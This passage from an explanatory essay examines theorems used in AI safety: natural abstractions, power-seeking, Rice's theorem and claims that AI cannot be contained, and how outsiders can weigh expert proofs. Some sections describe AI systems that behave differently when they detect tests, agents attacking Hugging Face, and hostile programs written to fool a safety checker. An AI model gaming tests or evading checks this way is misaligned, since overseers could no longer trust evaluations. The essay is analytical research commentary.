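Wentworth is better known for a research programme on *natural abstractions*. Its main hypothesis is that very different minds tend to learn the same concepts because the structure of the world makes some summaries much more useful than others. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but predicting its effects at a distance requires little more than its temperature and pressure. If AI systems learn roughly the same concepts as people, it should be easier to tell them what people want and to understand what they are doing. In the best case, human values would be among the shared concepts.

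An early result was the *telephone theorem*, which describes information passing along a chain, as in the children's game. Each link depends only on the one before it, so information about the start can never increase. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Far along the chain, whatever information remains passes from link to link almost perfectly. Wentworth took this as support for the idea that only a small summary of any system matters far away from it.

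Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the programme in 2023. They wrote out full proofs of the telephone theorem and one other, which had existed for about a year and a half only as sketches. They also found several gaps between the theorems and the hypothesis:

- The theorems measure how much information a concept contains, but not how hard it is to use. A message scrambled by a function that nobody can feasibly reverse contains as much information as the original.
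- The results depend on how someone divides the world into variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of either one reveals the side. If a physicist describes the same pair by its centre and the distance between the particles, only the centre reveals it, so the shared information disappears.
- The telephone theorem describes what happens infinitely far away, where even the rotation of a gear no longer matters. Most useful concepts apply at ordinary distances.
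- No theorem showed that the remaining summary is small, although Wentworth had described this as basically proven.

Wentworth also told them that a proof he had mentioned in a 2022 plan was wrong, and that he now thought the statement it was meant to prove had an 80% chance of being false. Someone who read only the plan would have counted the proof as progress.

He accepted most of the criticism. He agreed that the theorems ignored how minds represent concepts and that he needed versions for finite distances, and admitted he had been "a bit overexcited" about the small summaries. He disagreed about the choice of variables, arguing that physics gives people a strong reason to divide the world into nearby regions of space. Jenner and his colleagues doubted that this was enough, since physicists routinely use descriptions like the centre of a group of particles.

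### What the 2025 theorems repaired

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, restated the theory for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. They proved that Alice can be sure of translating her latent from Bob's, whatever latent he uses, exactly if hers meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Once Alice knows the latent, the separate parts of what she observes tell her nothing more about each other.
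- *Redundancy.* Each part of what she observes is enough by itself to work out the latent.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both. Alice can work out the temperature from any region of the gas, and once she knows it, she learns almost nothing about a distant region from the details of that one. The proof uses the fact that if Bob's latent explains how the regions are related, it must contain any information they share, including the temperature.

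These theorems still hold approximately when their conditions hold approximately, which answers the complaint about infinite distances. In one example, someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two batches nearly always give the same result unless the coin is almost fair, and the remaining uncertainty averages only about 0.06 bits.

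The choice of variables is now an explicit assumption, because the theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide their observations. The problem of representation remains, because the theorem shows that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but not that anyone could translate Bob's into Alice's in a reasonable time.

### A false theorem that specialists had tested

The 2025 theory relies on *deterministic* latents, which each part of the data fixes almost completely. An earlier version allowed *stochastic* latents, which can also contain random noise. Wentworth and Lorell introduced the stricter type in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* and wanted to show that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one that is nearly as good exists too. They offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025, and on 22 August they announced their own in the post *(∃ Stochastic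 Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists".

That proof relied on an earlier result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which says that replacing a latent with a random copy drawn from part of the data increases a certain error by at most a factor of nine. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood were trying to lower that bound when they found a case where the factor was above ten. In further cases the factor grew without limit, so the theorem is false for any fixed bound.

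The mistake was in an approximation. The proof first shrinks all the errors, then replaces a complicated measure of the difference between two probabilities with a simpler one that is accurate only if their ratio is close to 1. But the shrinking doesn't bring the ratio closer to 1. For example, dividing 0.4 and 0.1 by 1,000 gives 0.0004 and 0.0001, which differ by very little, but the first is still four times the second.

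Wentworth and Lorell had already seen similar counterexamples in their own numerical tests and attributed them to numerical error. One of the two people who found the mistake had the same reaction and spent a full day looking for a bug in his code, because he and his colleague had worked through the proof and felt confident of every step. They became convinced only after repeating the calculation with software that handles very small numbers more precisely. Everyone involved was a specialist, and for a while their trust in the proof led them to dismiss the evidence against it.

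After checking the counterexample, Wentworth and Lorell quickly posted that they were more than 80% sure the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory, and then reported each attempt to repair it. The online version of *Natural Latents* now has a note saying that the proof failed. The proof of the translation theorem doesn't depend on the failed one, but Wentworth and Lorell had lost their reason for thinking that deterministic latents were general enough.

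The people who found the error also helped with the repair. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, showed that two simple deterministic latents are always available. One copies part of the data, and the other is a constant. Suppose two fair coins show the same face 90% of the time. Copying one coin leaves an error of about 0.47 bits, while the constant leaves about 0.53. If the coins agree only 60% of the time, the constant's error is just 0.03 bits. In the families of examples that Harwood and Gillen tested, the best deterministic latent never seemed to have more than twice the error of the best stochastic one. This suggested that the original conjecture was true even though its proof was wrong.

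Wentworth and Lorell posted a new proof on 11 August 2026, almost a year after the first. Few people can check it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the topic.

### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, published at a major conference in 2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues ask which actions are best for most goals. They model the world as a set of states with moves between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* collects as much reward as possible over time.

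Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or stay on and then settle in one of two other states, and only the final state matters. If the rewards are random, each of the three final states is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal two thirds of the time. With nine other states instead of two, it is optimal nine times out of ten. The result doesn't require random rewards. Any three different rewards can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward goes to a state the robot can reach only by staying on.

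People have cited the theorem as evidence that advanced AI systems will seek power by default. It assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely, a certain symmetry among the agent's options, and an optimal policy. Its claim about "most" reward functions refers to most of the ways to rearrange the rewards, whereas developers choose rewards for a purpose. Turner and colleagues cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

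Even when all the assumptions hold, an action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. An appendix to the paper describes an example, which Turner included again in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A small map gives the same numbers. An agent can go to place 2 or straight to place 3. At place 2 it can stay or move on to place 3, and from place 3 it can settle in either of two final places.

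Going to place 2 keeps three options open. The best of three random rewards between 0 and 1 averages 3/4, while the best of two averages 2/3, so place 2 offers more power. But going there is optimal only when place 2 itself has the highest reward of the three, which happens a third of the time; otherwise it is a detour. According to the dissertation, it is wrong to think that optimal policies seek power by definition.

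Turner also came to doubt inferences from optimal policies to trained systems. In a 2022 essay he argued that training a system with rewards doesn't generally make it aim to get reward. If he is right, a theorem about policies that collect as much reward as possible is weak evidence about what trained systems will do. Trained systems may still seek power for reasons the theorem doesn't address.

### The case for theorem-led research

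Defenders of this kind of research know about these failures and think theorems are worth the trouble. Tests can cover only systems that exist and situations somebody has thought of. A theorem can cover systems of any size, situations far from those in training, later versions of the same system, and opponents who are looking for a weakness. That matters most if people have only one or a few chances to get a powerful system right.

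A theorem can also be useful when it depends on something unproved. One researcher said he would be comfortable turning on an AI system that was safe if and only if the Goldbach conjecture is true. The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but mathematicians have very good reasons to believe it.

Critics reply that assumptions fail in practice in ways nobody expects. In one thought experiment, a team proves that its training process will produce a safe system. The proof treats training as a smooth path, but real training moves in small jumps. At a point where the path divides, one jump takes the system down the wrong branch, and the proof no longer applies.

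A defender answered that this would be theory done badly, and that researchers should begin with weak assumptions that clearly hold, test the results, and only then build on them. The theory of algorithms developed in much this way, and its results apply to real computers with minor adjustments. This approach is reasonable, but it depends on somebody checking the assumptions, and people hardly examined completeness for years because it looked like a weak and obvious one.

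Wentworth defends a looser style. He thinks that formalising an idea too early can commit researchers to the wrong definitions, and that academics often add rigour to protect themselves from criticism rather than to find the truth. Chan, Lang and Jenner agreed that this happens but still wanted more precision, partly because readers of informal work find it hard to tell a theorem from a conjecture. Jenner's team had written the review partly because some newcomers to the field were too optimistic about its progress.

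### How the problems came to light

| Problem | Who found it | How long it took | Would a proof assistant have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited theorems allow agents with incomplete preferences | Thornley, a philosopher | About 16 years | Only if someone had tried to formalise the claim about exploitation |
| Theorems about natural abstractions left key claims unsupported | Chan, Lang and Jenner, while explaining the programme to others | About a year and a half for the main theorems | It would have exposed missing steps in proofs, but not the doubtful choice of variables |
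| The resampling theorem was false | Gillen and Harwood, while trying to improve it | Less than a year | Yes |
| A theorem about optimal policies served as evidence about trained systems | Turner and colleagues, who warned about it themselves | They included the warning in the published paper | No, because the theorem is correct |

The problem Thornley found went unnoticed the longest, although finding it took the least mathematics. Thornley only had to look up what each theorem states and compare it with the claim. Gillen and Harwood needed far more technical skill to find an error, but they found it much sooner because they were trying to build on the result. These times probably understate how long such mistakes last, because they cover only the mistakes that somebody has found.

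A proof assistant would have stopped the resampling theorem, because a sound kernel can't accept a proof of a false statement. It could also have helped with the coherence theorems. Anyone trying to prove in Lean that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation would have had to add completeness as an assumption, and a reader could then have asked why an AI system should satisfy it. Lean would have accepted the proof of the power-seeking theorem, but the file would not have included the doubtful step from optimal policies to trained systems.

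## Theorems that say AI safety cannot be verified

People also use correct theorems to argue that nobody can ever verify the safety of an AI system. Here too, the conclusions usually go beyond what the theorems prove. Most of these arguments go back to a result that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Its proof is short enough for an outsider to follow in full.

### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

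Rice's theorem shows that every non-trivial property of program behaviour is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can determine, for every program, whether it has that property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never pays out more than 100" is one example. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as "has fewer than 100 lines", which a program can check by counting.

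The proof starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be undecidable. Suppose a halting checker could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if the checker answers "stops", and stops if the checker answers "runs forever". When D is given its own text, either answer about D is wrong, so no such checker exists.

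Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, derived a safety version from this:

1. Suppose a safety checker exists that can always tell, in finite time, whether a given program will ever do harm.
2. Take any program P and any input for it.
3. Write a second program, Q, with two lines. The first runs P on its input, cut off from the outside world. The second does something harmful, such as paying 1,000 to a stranger.
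4. If P stops, Q goes on to its second line and does harm. If P never stops, Q never reaches that line and does no harm.
5. Run the safety checker on Q. If the answer is "harmful", P stops. If it is "harmless", P runs forever.

The safety checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program P. That is impossible, so no such checker exists. The argument works for any definition of harm, as long as a program can cause the harm and can also run P without causing it.

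### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that every safety checker gives a wrong answer, or no answer, for at least one program, but not that any particular program is impossible to verify. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof.

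The purchasing agent's guard is a particular program, and the budget theorem covers every possible sequence of purchases without running any of them. The agent behind the guard can be any program, even Q. If Q submitted a payment of 1,000 to a stranger, the guard would block it, whether or not anyone could have predicted the attempt. The guarantee is narrow, however. If the agent can be any program, no method can always tell whether it will ever place an order.

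Specialists can also settle every case of a hard problem up to a certain size, even when no general method exists. The *busy beaver* problem is to find which of the very simple machines with n internal states runs longest before stopping. No program can solve this for every n. Alfonseca and colleagues used the problem to show how hard it is to inspect even tiny programs. In 2021 the case n = 5 was still open, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled that case with a formal proof in Coq, now called Rocq. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and the longest-running machine that does stop takes 47,176,870 steps. But this was the first new value in over 40 years, and as Alfonseca and colleagues point out, the complexity of the method needed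 grows without limit as n increases.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, a preprint without peer review, argues that if a gatekeeper approves programs only on evidence of safety under a fixed set of rules, and those rules never approve a harmful program, then there is a safe program they can't approve. This program searches for evidence that would get it approved, and does harm only if it finds some. If such evidence existed, the rules would have approved a harmful program, so there is none, and the program searches forever without doing harm. Anyone who trusts the rules can follow this argument and see that the program is safe, so a different set of rules could approve it.

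### Why clean runs do not prove safety

An agent's past behavior can disprove a claim that it is safe but can't prove it. If a bank statement shows that the purchasing agent spent 130, the claim that it never spends more than 100 is false, and anyone can check this. A year of statements showing no spending above 100 would fit a safe agent, but also one that will overspend tomorrow.

Kang and Kim use this difference to compare OpenAI's mathematics papers with its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In both cases an AI model proposed candidates and a program tested them. One valid proof shows that a theorem is provable, and one working attack shows that a system is unsafe, but failing to find an attack doesn't show that the system is safe. Kang and Kim prove that a better AI model can't remove this limit. If a search for attacks stops after a fixed number of attempts and reports that none exist,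 it will be wrong about infinitely many programs, however well the model chooses what to try. A better model finds more attacks in the same number of attempts, so its failure to find one is stronger evidence of safety, but not proof.

Pérez-Acle gives the example of a purchasing program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and overspends as soon as it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which testing alone could never prove. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test a company could afford to run, but nobody can currently prove that it is safe.

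Test runs without violations are still evidence about how ordinary systems behave. If 3,000 independent test runs produce no violation, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 goes wrong. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), another preprint, examines what happens when a system can distinguish tests from real use. In one example, an agent must cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the real ones do. An agent that takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a dangerous shortcut otherwise will pass every test.

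Santos-Grueiro proves that if two systems behave identically in every test but differently elsewhere, those tests cannot distinguish them. This is almost true by definition, so the theorem's importance depends on whether real AI systems fit the description. As evidence that they can, he trained a small language model to comply when the prompt openly marked a test, and it behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. He states that his theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result". It covers only conclusions drawn from behaviour, so it does not affect a proof about the guard's code.

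He also derives a formula showing that the less a system can learn about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in real use. If its observations reveal at most 0.007 bits of information about this (the result of a coin toss is one bit), the probability of any action can differ by at most about 10 percentage points between tests and real use. A developer who relies on tests should therefore be able to explain why the system couldn't recognise them.

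Some requirements are even harder to test, such as a rule that every supplier must eventually get a reply. No record can show that the agent has broken this rule, because the reply may still come, and none can show that the agent will always follow it. If the rule instead requires a reply within 24 hours, a single late reply in the record proves a violation. An outsider who finds "eventually" in a specification can ask for a deadline.

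### From "no general checker" to "cannot be contained"

Alfonseca and colleagues published their argument in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and the theorem is correct. To apply it to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent system must be able to run any program on any input. They conclude that no method can solve the problem of containing such a system.

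CSER objected that being able to run any program doesn't mean a system will run arbitrary ones. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people choose what to work on for reasons. Engineers could also design an AI system so that it never runs arbitrary programs.

The article's definition of "containable" is also unusually strict. It requires a control that blocks all harmful actions and no others. The company's guard has a limit of 97 to allow for card fees, so it refuses a single purchase of 98, even though a 2% fee would bring the cost to only 99.96. By this definition the guard doesn't contain the agent, although the agent can't overspend. The theorem doesn't rule out overly cautious controls like this one, which do contain a system in the ordinary sense of the word.

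Publicity for the article left out these conditions. *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from one author's research institute, IMDEA Networks, reported that the team had shown it "would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". A 2026 article, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, overreaches in a similar way. It argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably, and leaves the formal proof to a supplement. Those theorems show that some programs are unpredictable, but not that a given AI system will behave like one of them.

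Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*. They accept that no method can judge every AI system, and recommend designing systems so that people can verify them. A basic neural network does a fixed amount of calculation and then stops. If its inputs have a fixed length, a computer could in principle check every possible input.

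A message of 100 characters, at eight bits per character, has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values, a number with 241 digits. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that checking them all, though possible in principle, is infeasible. They suggest a filter that inspects each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default, much as the guard refuses an unaffordable purchase. The filter needs an exact definition of an acceptable output, which they consider the main difficulty.

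Melo and colleagues' title is too strong, because knowing that a program always stops is not enough to make its safety decidable. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program, P, for n steps, and does harm if P has stopped by then. It always stops, but it is harmless for every n exactly if P never stops, so its safety can be as hard to decide as the halting problem. The length of the inputs must therefore be limited too. An AI agent that runs in a loop can also break the guarantee, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that forces it to stop after a fixed number of steps. In a 2024 preprint of the work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, they caution that making the question decidable doesn't make the system aligned.

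Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to them in a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment. But an AI system that rewrites itself becomes a different system, and he proves that no method can always tell in advance whether a safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that only narrow AI, which has stopped changing its behaviour, can have a lasting safety certificate.

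The theorem applies to a method that must judge every possible change. A company could retrain its purchasing agent every night but install a new guard only if it comes with a checked proof of the budget theorem. The agent would keep changing, and the budget limit would still hold. Gumbau Mezquita considers that such arrangements sacrifice generality, because the system can no longer change in every possible way. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on how he defines "general".

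Another preprint, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), also has a title that is stronger than its text. It cites Agarwal's result that checking a safety property for all inputs is *NP-hard* for simple neural networks. This means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But the preprint states that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify.

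### When a program is written to fool the checker

CSER argued in 2021 that unpredictable programs take deliberate effort to write and that engineers almost never encounter them. This argument is weaker now because AI agents write and run new programs all the time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used programs they had written themselves. A gatekeeper may therefore have to judge code that nobody designed to be checkable, and a hostile AI system could deliberately write unpredictable programs.

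Pérez-Acle shows that the usual practical answers, that real computers are finite and that programs can be given a time limit, don't remove this problem. Every question about a finite computer is decidable, but a program with just 300 bits of memory, enough for about 38 characters of text, can be in 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For the time limit, suppose programs may run for an hour, and a checker has to predict whether each one will do harm within that time. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the prediction is wrong if the checker finishes well within the hour. For some programs, an always-correct check therefore takes roughly as long as running them.

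Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. When Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, short tests usually gave the right answer. This would be more reassuring to a company that fears accidents than to one that fears an intelligent opponent.

The best reply is that a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program. It can refuse anything that arrives without a proof, including a program written to fool the checker. It can also let a program run and block any forbidden action it attempts, as the purchasing guard does. Pérez-Acle himself proves that a gatekeeper can admit every program it must allow and none it must refuse, provided that a computer can recognise some class of programs that contains all the ones that must be allowed and no forbidden ones.

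This reply refutes the claim that safety guarantees are impossible, but the gatekeeper will refuse some safe programs and can block only the harm it recognises. Alfonseca and colleagues think that such restrictions would make a superintelligent system useless against problems such as epidemics and poverty. They may be right, but their theorem doesn't measure how much useful work the restrictions would prevent. Developers can find that out only by building and testing restricted systems.

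### Questions about "all", "some" and "this system"

Suppose a consultant tells the company that, by Rice's theorem, nobody can verify its purchasing agent. A manager who knows no mathematics can ask:

- Does the theorem rule out a method that works for all programs, and do we need one? The company needs a proof about one guard.
- Must the method answer "safe" or "unsafe" in all cases, or may it answer "I don't know"? A guard that refuses whenever it is unsure can still keep the agent within its budget.
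- Which programs are the "some" that defeat the method? If the only examples are programs written to contradict their checker, the manager can ask who might submit one.
- Which assumption of the theorem does this system meet? It might run code from strangers, for example, or change its own guard without a new proof.
- Does the theorem rule out predicting harm, or also blocking it?

The manager can also use the first two questions to catch a company that promises too much. If the company claims that its scanner sorts all programs into safe and unsafe without error, Rice's theorem shows that the claim is false, and the manager doesn't need to see the scanner's code.

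The consultant may struggle to answer the fourth question. If the only reason for applying the theorem to the purchasing agent is that the agent is a computer program, the same reasoning would apply to CSER's example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops.

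## How someone who cannot follow a proof can weigh the experts

A manager who asks a consultant whether an impossibility theorem applies to the company's purchasing agent still has to decide whether to believe the answer. Philosophers have studied this problem for decades, and many think a person can rationally believe an expert without being able to understand the expert's reasons.

### Believing on someone else's reasons

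In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer. He also believes relativity theory, although he struggled with first-year calculus and may never be able to follow the case for it. He argues that such beliefs are rational if he has good reasons to think someone else has good reasons to hold them. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each would hold a smaller share of the evidence.

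Someone who asks a second expert about the first still depends on an expert's word. This makes the chain of trust longer, and the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. In a 1991 paper, Hardwig added that the people in the chain must be honest, competent, careful and aware of the limits of their own knowledge. In the seminars that studied Voevodsky's faulty lemma, the chain probably didn't end with anyone who had the evidence.

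Hardwig concludes that a layperson can't rationally refuse to defer to people they accept as experts, and that only another expert can judge the layperson's objections. This is reasonable for the validity of a proof, but the accountant, not the logician, is the expert on a safety claim's assumptions about fees and refunds.

### Proofs that don't depend on the author's word

Mathematicians try to shorten the chain of testimony. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) argues that they accept only *transferable* proofs, which can convince a relevant expert who just considers the steps. He told Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, that a proof should let readers come to know the result for themselves without relying on the author's testimony.

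This standard rules out, for example, treating the Miller-Rabin test, a fast test for prime numbers, as a proof. The test does a calculation with the number in question and a smaller number chosen at random. A prime always passes, while a number that isn't prime passes with at most a quarter of the smaller numbers, so its chance of passing ten times in a row is at most (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Ordinary proofs are almost certainly wrong more often than that, yet mathematicians don't accept the test as a proof. Easwaran argues that this is because the reader has to trust the author to have chosen the smaller numbers at random. For example, 2,047 passes the test with the number 2, although it equals 23 × 89. An author who wanted it to look prime could report that one result and leave out the failures.

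Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good grounds for rejecting probabilistic proofs completely, and later replied to Easwaran in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*. Computer proofs are also hard to classify. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg note that no expert becomes convinced of the four-colour theorem by working through its 1,482 cases. A regulator needs only ordinary justification, which an expert's word can provide and which Tanswell and Berg distinguish from *mathematical* justification.

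If a proof is transferable, meaning any competent stranger can check it, its author can't control who does. This helps even a regulator who can't read the proof, because a stranger's approval is stronger evidence than a colleague's.

### Is Lean one more authority?

In his essay Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman compares trust in Lean to an appeal to authority. He believes results that Lean has verified, but he says he doesn't *know* that OpenAI's theorems are true until he has studied them. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. If you try to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, you fail, and failing convinces you that two is the maximum. A certificate from Lean gives you the same fact without that experience.

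Friedman is right by Hardwig's account, because someone who relies on Lean relies on reasons they don't have. But Lean is a much better authority than a person. Nobody can inspect the checking a mathematician reports having done, whereas anyone with a computer, including people who want to find a mistake, can repeat Lean's check and test whether it accepts false proofs. The outsider only needs to know whether people have done this, and there is far more evidence about whether Lean works than about one mathematician's judgement of one proof.

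Lean can't judge whether the formal statement is faithful, so there the outsider still depends on experts.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose an expert accepts 95% of valid proofs and 30% of flawed ones, and an outsider thinks a particular proof is as likely to be valid as flawed. Out of 100 valid and 100 flawed proofs, the expert would accept 95 valid ones and 30 flawed ones. So if the expert accepts this proof, the chance that it is valid is 95/125, or 76%.

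A second expert with the same rates checks those 125 proofs without knowing what the first one thought. The second accepts about 90 valid proofs and 9 flawed ones, which raises the outsider's confidence in a proof that both accept to 91%. If the second expert just follows the first, the second accepts all 125, and the outsider's confidence stays at 76%.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves the general rule. Let X and Y be two experts. After X accepts a proof, Y's acceptance multiplies the odds that it is valid by

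P(Y accepts | X accepts, proof valid) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, proof flawed)

If expert X endorses a proof and expert Y agrees, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the proof is valid by the probability that Y would agree if it were valid, divided by the probability that Y would agree if it were not. If Y always copies X, this ratio is 1/1, so the odds don't change. They also don't change if Y copies X 80% of the time whether or not the proof is valid, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1. Y's opinion counts only if Y would sometimes catch a mistake that X missed.

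| Opinions the outsider hears | Chance that the proof is valid |
|---|---|
| One acceptance | 76% |
| Two, the second from a follower | 76% |
| Two, the second from someone who copies half the time and otherwise checks | 83% |
| Two independent acceptances | 91% |
| Three independent acceptances | 97% |
| Two independent acceptances and one independent rejection | 42% |

In the last row, the minority is more likely to be right, so an outsider who went with the majority would probably be wrong. An expert with these rates rejects 70% of flawed proofs but only 5% of valid ones. A rejection is therefore 14 times as likely if the proof is flawed, while an acceptance is only about 3 times as likely if the proof is valid.

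The chance that a claim is valid also depends on how often claims of this kind are valid. If only one in ten is, one acceptance raises the chance to 26%, and two independent acceptances raise it to 53%.

Experts who never speak to each other can still share a blind spot. If one flawed proof in ten contains a mistake that nobody trained in the field would notice, and the overall rates stay the same, the probability that a proof is correct after two experts accept it is 86% instead of 91%. Further acceptances from within the field cannot raise it above 91%.

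In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that opinions which depend on each other can sometimes add evidence, and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. If a follower is good at choosing whom to follow, the choice is some evidence for the leader, but it is very little evidence in a field with only one leader to choose.

Mathematicians themselves seem to value having several people check a proof. *The role of testimony in mathematics*, by Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen, discusses when mathematicians rely on each other's word. According to a summary on the Diversity Reading List, a mathematician has much to gain from insisting that several experts have checked a proof before she builds on it without reading it herself.

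### Five kinds of evidence in a small field

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests, and track records. All five get weaker in a field of a few dozen people who trained, funded and reviewed one another, which describes some parts of AI safety theory fairly well.

An outsider can't judge most of the premises in a technical argument but can watch experts debate it. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman puts much less trust in quick, smooth replies, because a witness can be coached to give them. In a small field the debate may never take place, since people who think the whole approach is mistaken tend to work on something else, so the outsider may have to find an opponent. The gap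 in the coherence theorems stayed open for about 16 years, until a philosopher compared the theorems with the claim.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople should assume experts who agree are independent unless they have reason to think otherwise. Goldman replied that people who work on the same subject are very often influenced by the same third person. Where a few dozen researchers have taught each other, an outsider should assume their views are not independent and ask each of them how they came to accept the result. Agreement from someone who learned the proof from its author still adds evidence if that person then tried to break it in ways the author hadn't considered, but not if they only heard a good talk about it.

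Credentials are another form of agreement among experts, since a degree shows that established people in a field think the holder knows the subject. In a small field, those people are often the ones whose judgement is in question. A doctorate in logic or probability from outside that group is better evidence that someone can check a proof. Lack of status, though, is weak evidence of error. Yitang Zhang was a little-known lecturer in 2013 when he proved a famous result about gaps between primes, and a leading journal accepted it within weeks.

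To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An outsider can usually find out who paid an expert, but a bias shared by a whole field is harder to see. If the theorem that justifies a research programme fails, everybody in the programme loses, including the people who would normally review it. Acceptance of a proof is therefore most valuable when it comes from someone who would have gained by finding a flaw.

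Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but when the day comes, anyone can see whether the astronomers were right. No comparable observation can test theorems about superintelligent agents, or none early enough to be useful. As a partial substitute, an outsider can count how many of an author's earlier proofs later needed correcting, or were confirmed when someone formalised them. But even a bad record can mislead. Louis de Branges had already announced false proofs when, in 1984, he claimed to have proved the Bieberbach conjecture, which dated from 1916. Many colleagues were reluctant to read his long manuscript, but a seminar in Leningrad worked through it with him and confirmed the proof.

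*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) rejects the attempt to weigh experts this way, arguing that such methods won't reliably move a layperson from doubt to a better-justified judgement. That seems right when every kind of evidence traces back to the same few people. But a layperson who can't reach a judgement can still postpone the decision or pay for a new check of the proof.

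### The abc conjecture

Disputes about proofs usually end quickly. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* recounts how Edward Nelson claimed in 2011 that the basic axioms of arithmetic contradict each other, then withdrew the claim after someone pointed out a subtle flaw. The dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture has lasted much longer.

The abc conjecture is about sums a + b = c in whole numbers with no common factor. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, these primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly less than c. The conjecture is that c is rarely much larger than this product. More precisely, if you raise the product to any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01, c exceeds the result in only finitely many cases.

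In August 2012, Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted a proof that filled four papers and more than 500 pages. It relied on a theory of his own that almost nobody else knew. A small group, many of them his colleagues or collaborators, studied the proof and said it was correct. Other number theorists, working separately, got stuck at the same place, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper.

In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German experts in neighbouring fields, spent several days discussing the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto. They reported that the corollary's proof had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki answered that they had simplified his theory until it no longer made sense. The two sides disagree partly about when mathematicians may treat different copies of the same mathematical object as identical.

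In 2021, a journal run by Mochizuki's own institute published his four papers, but this changed few minds. He was the journal's chief editor, though he took no part in the decision.

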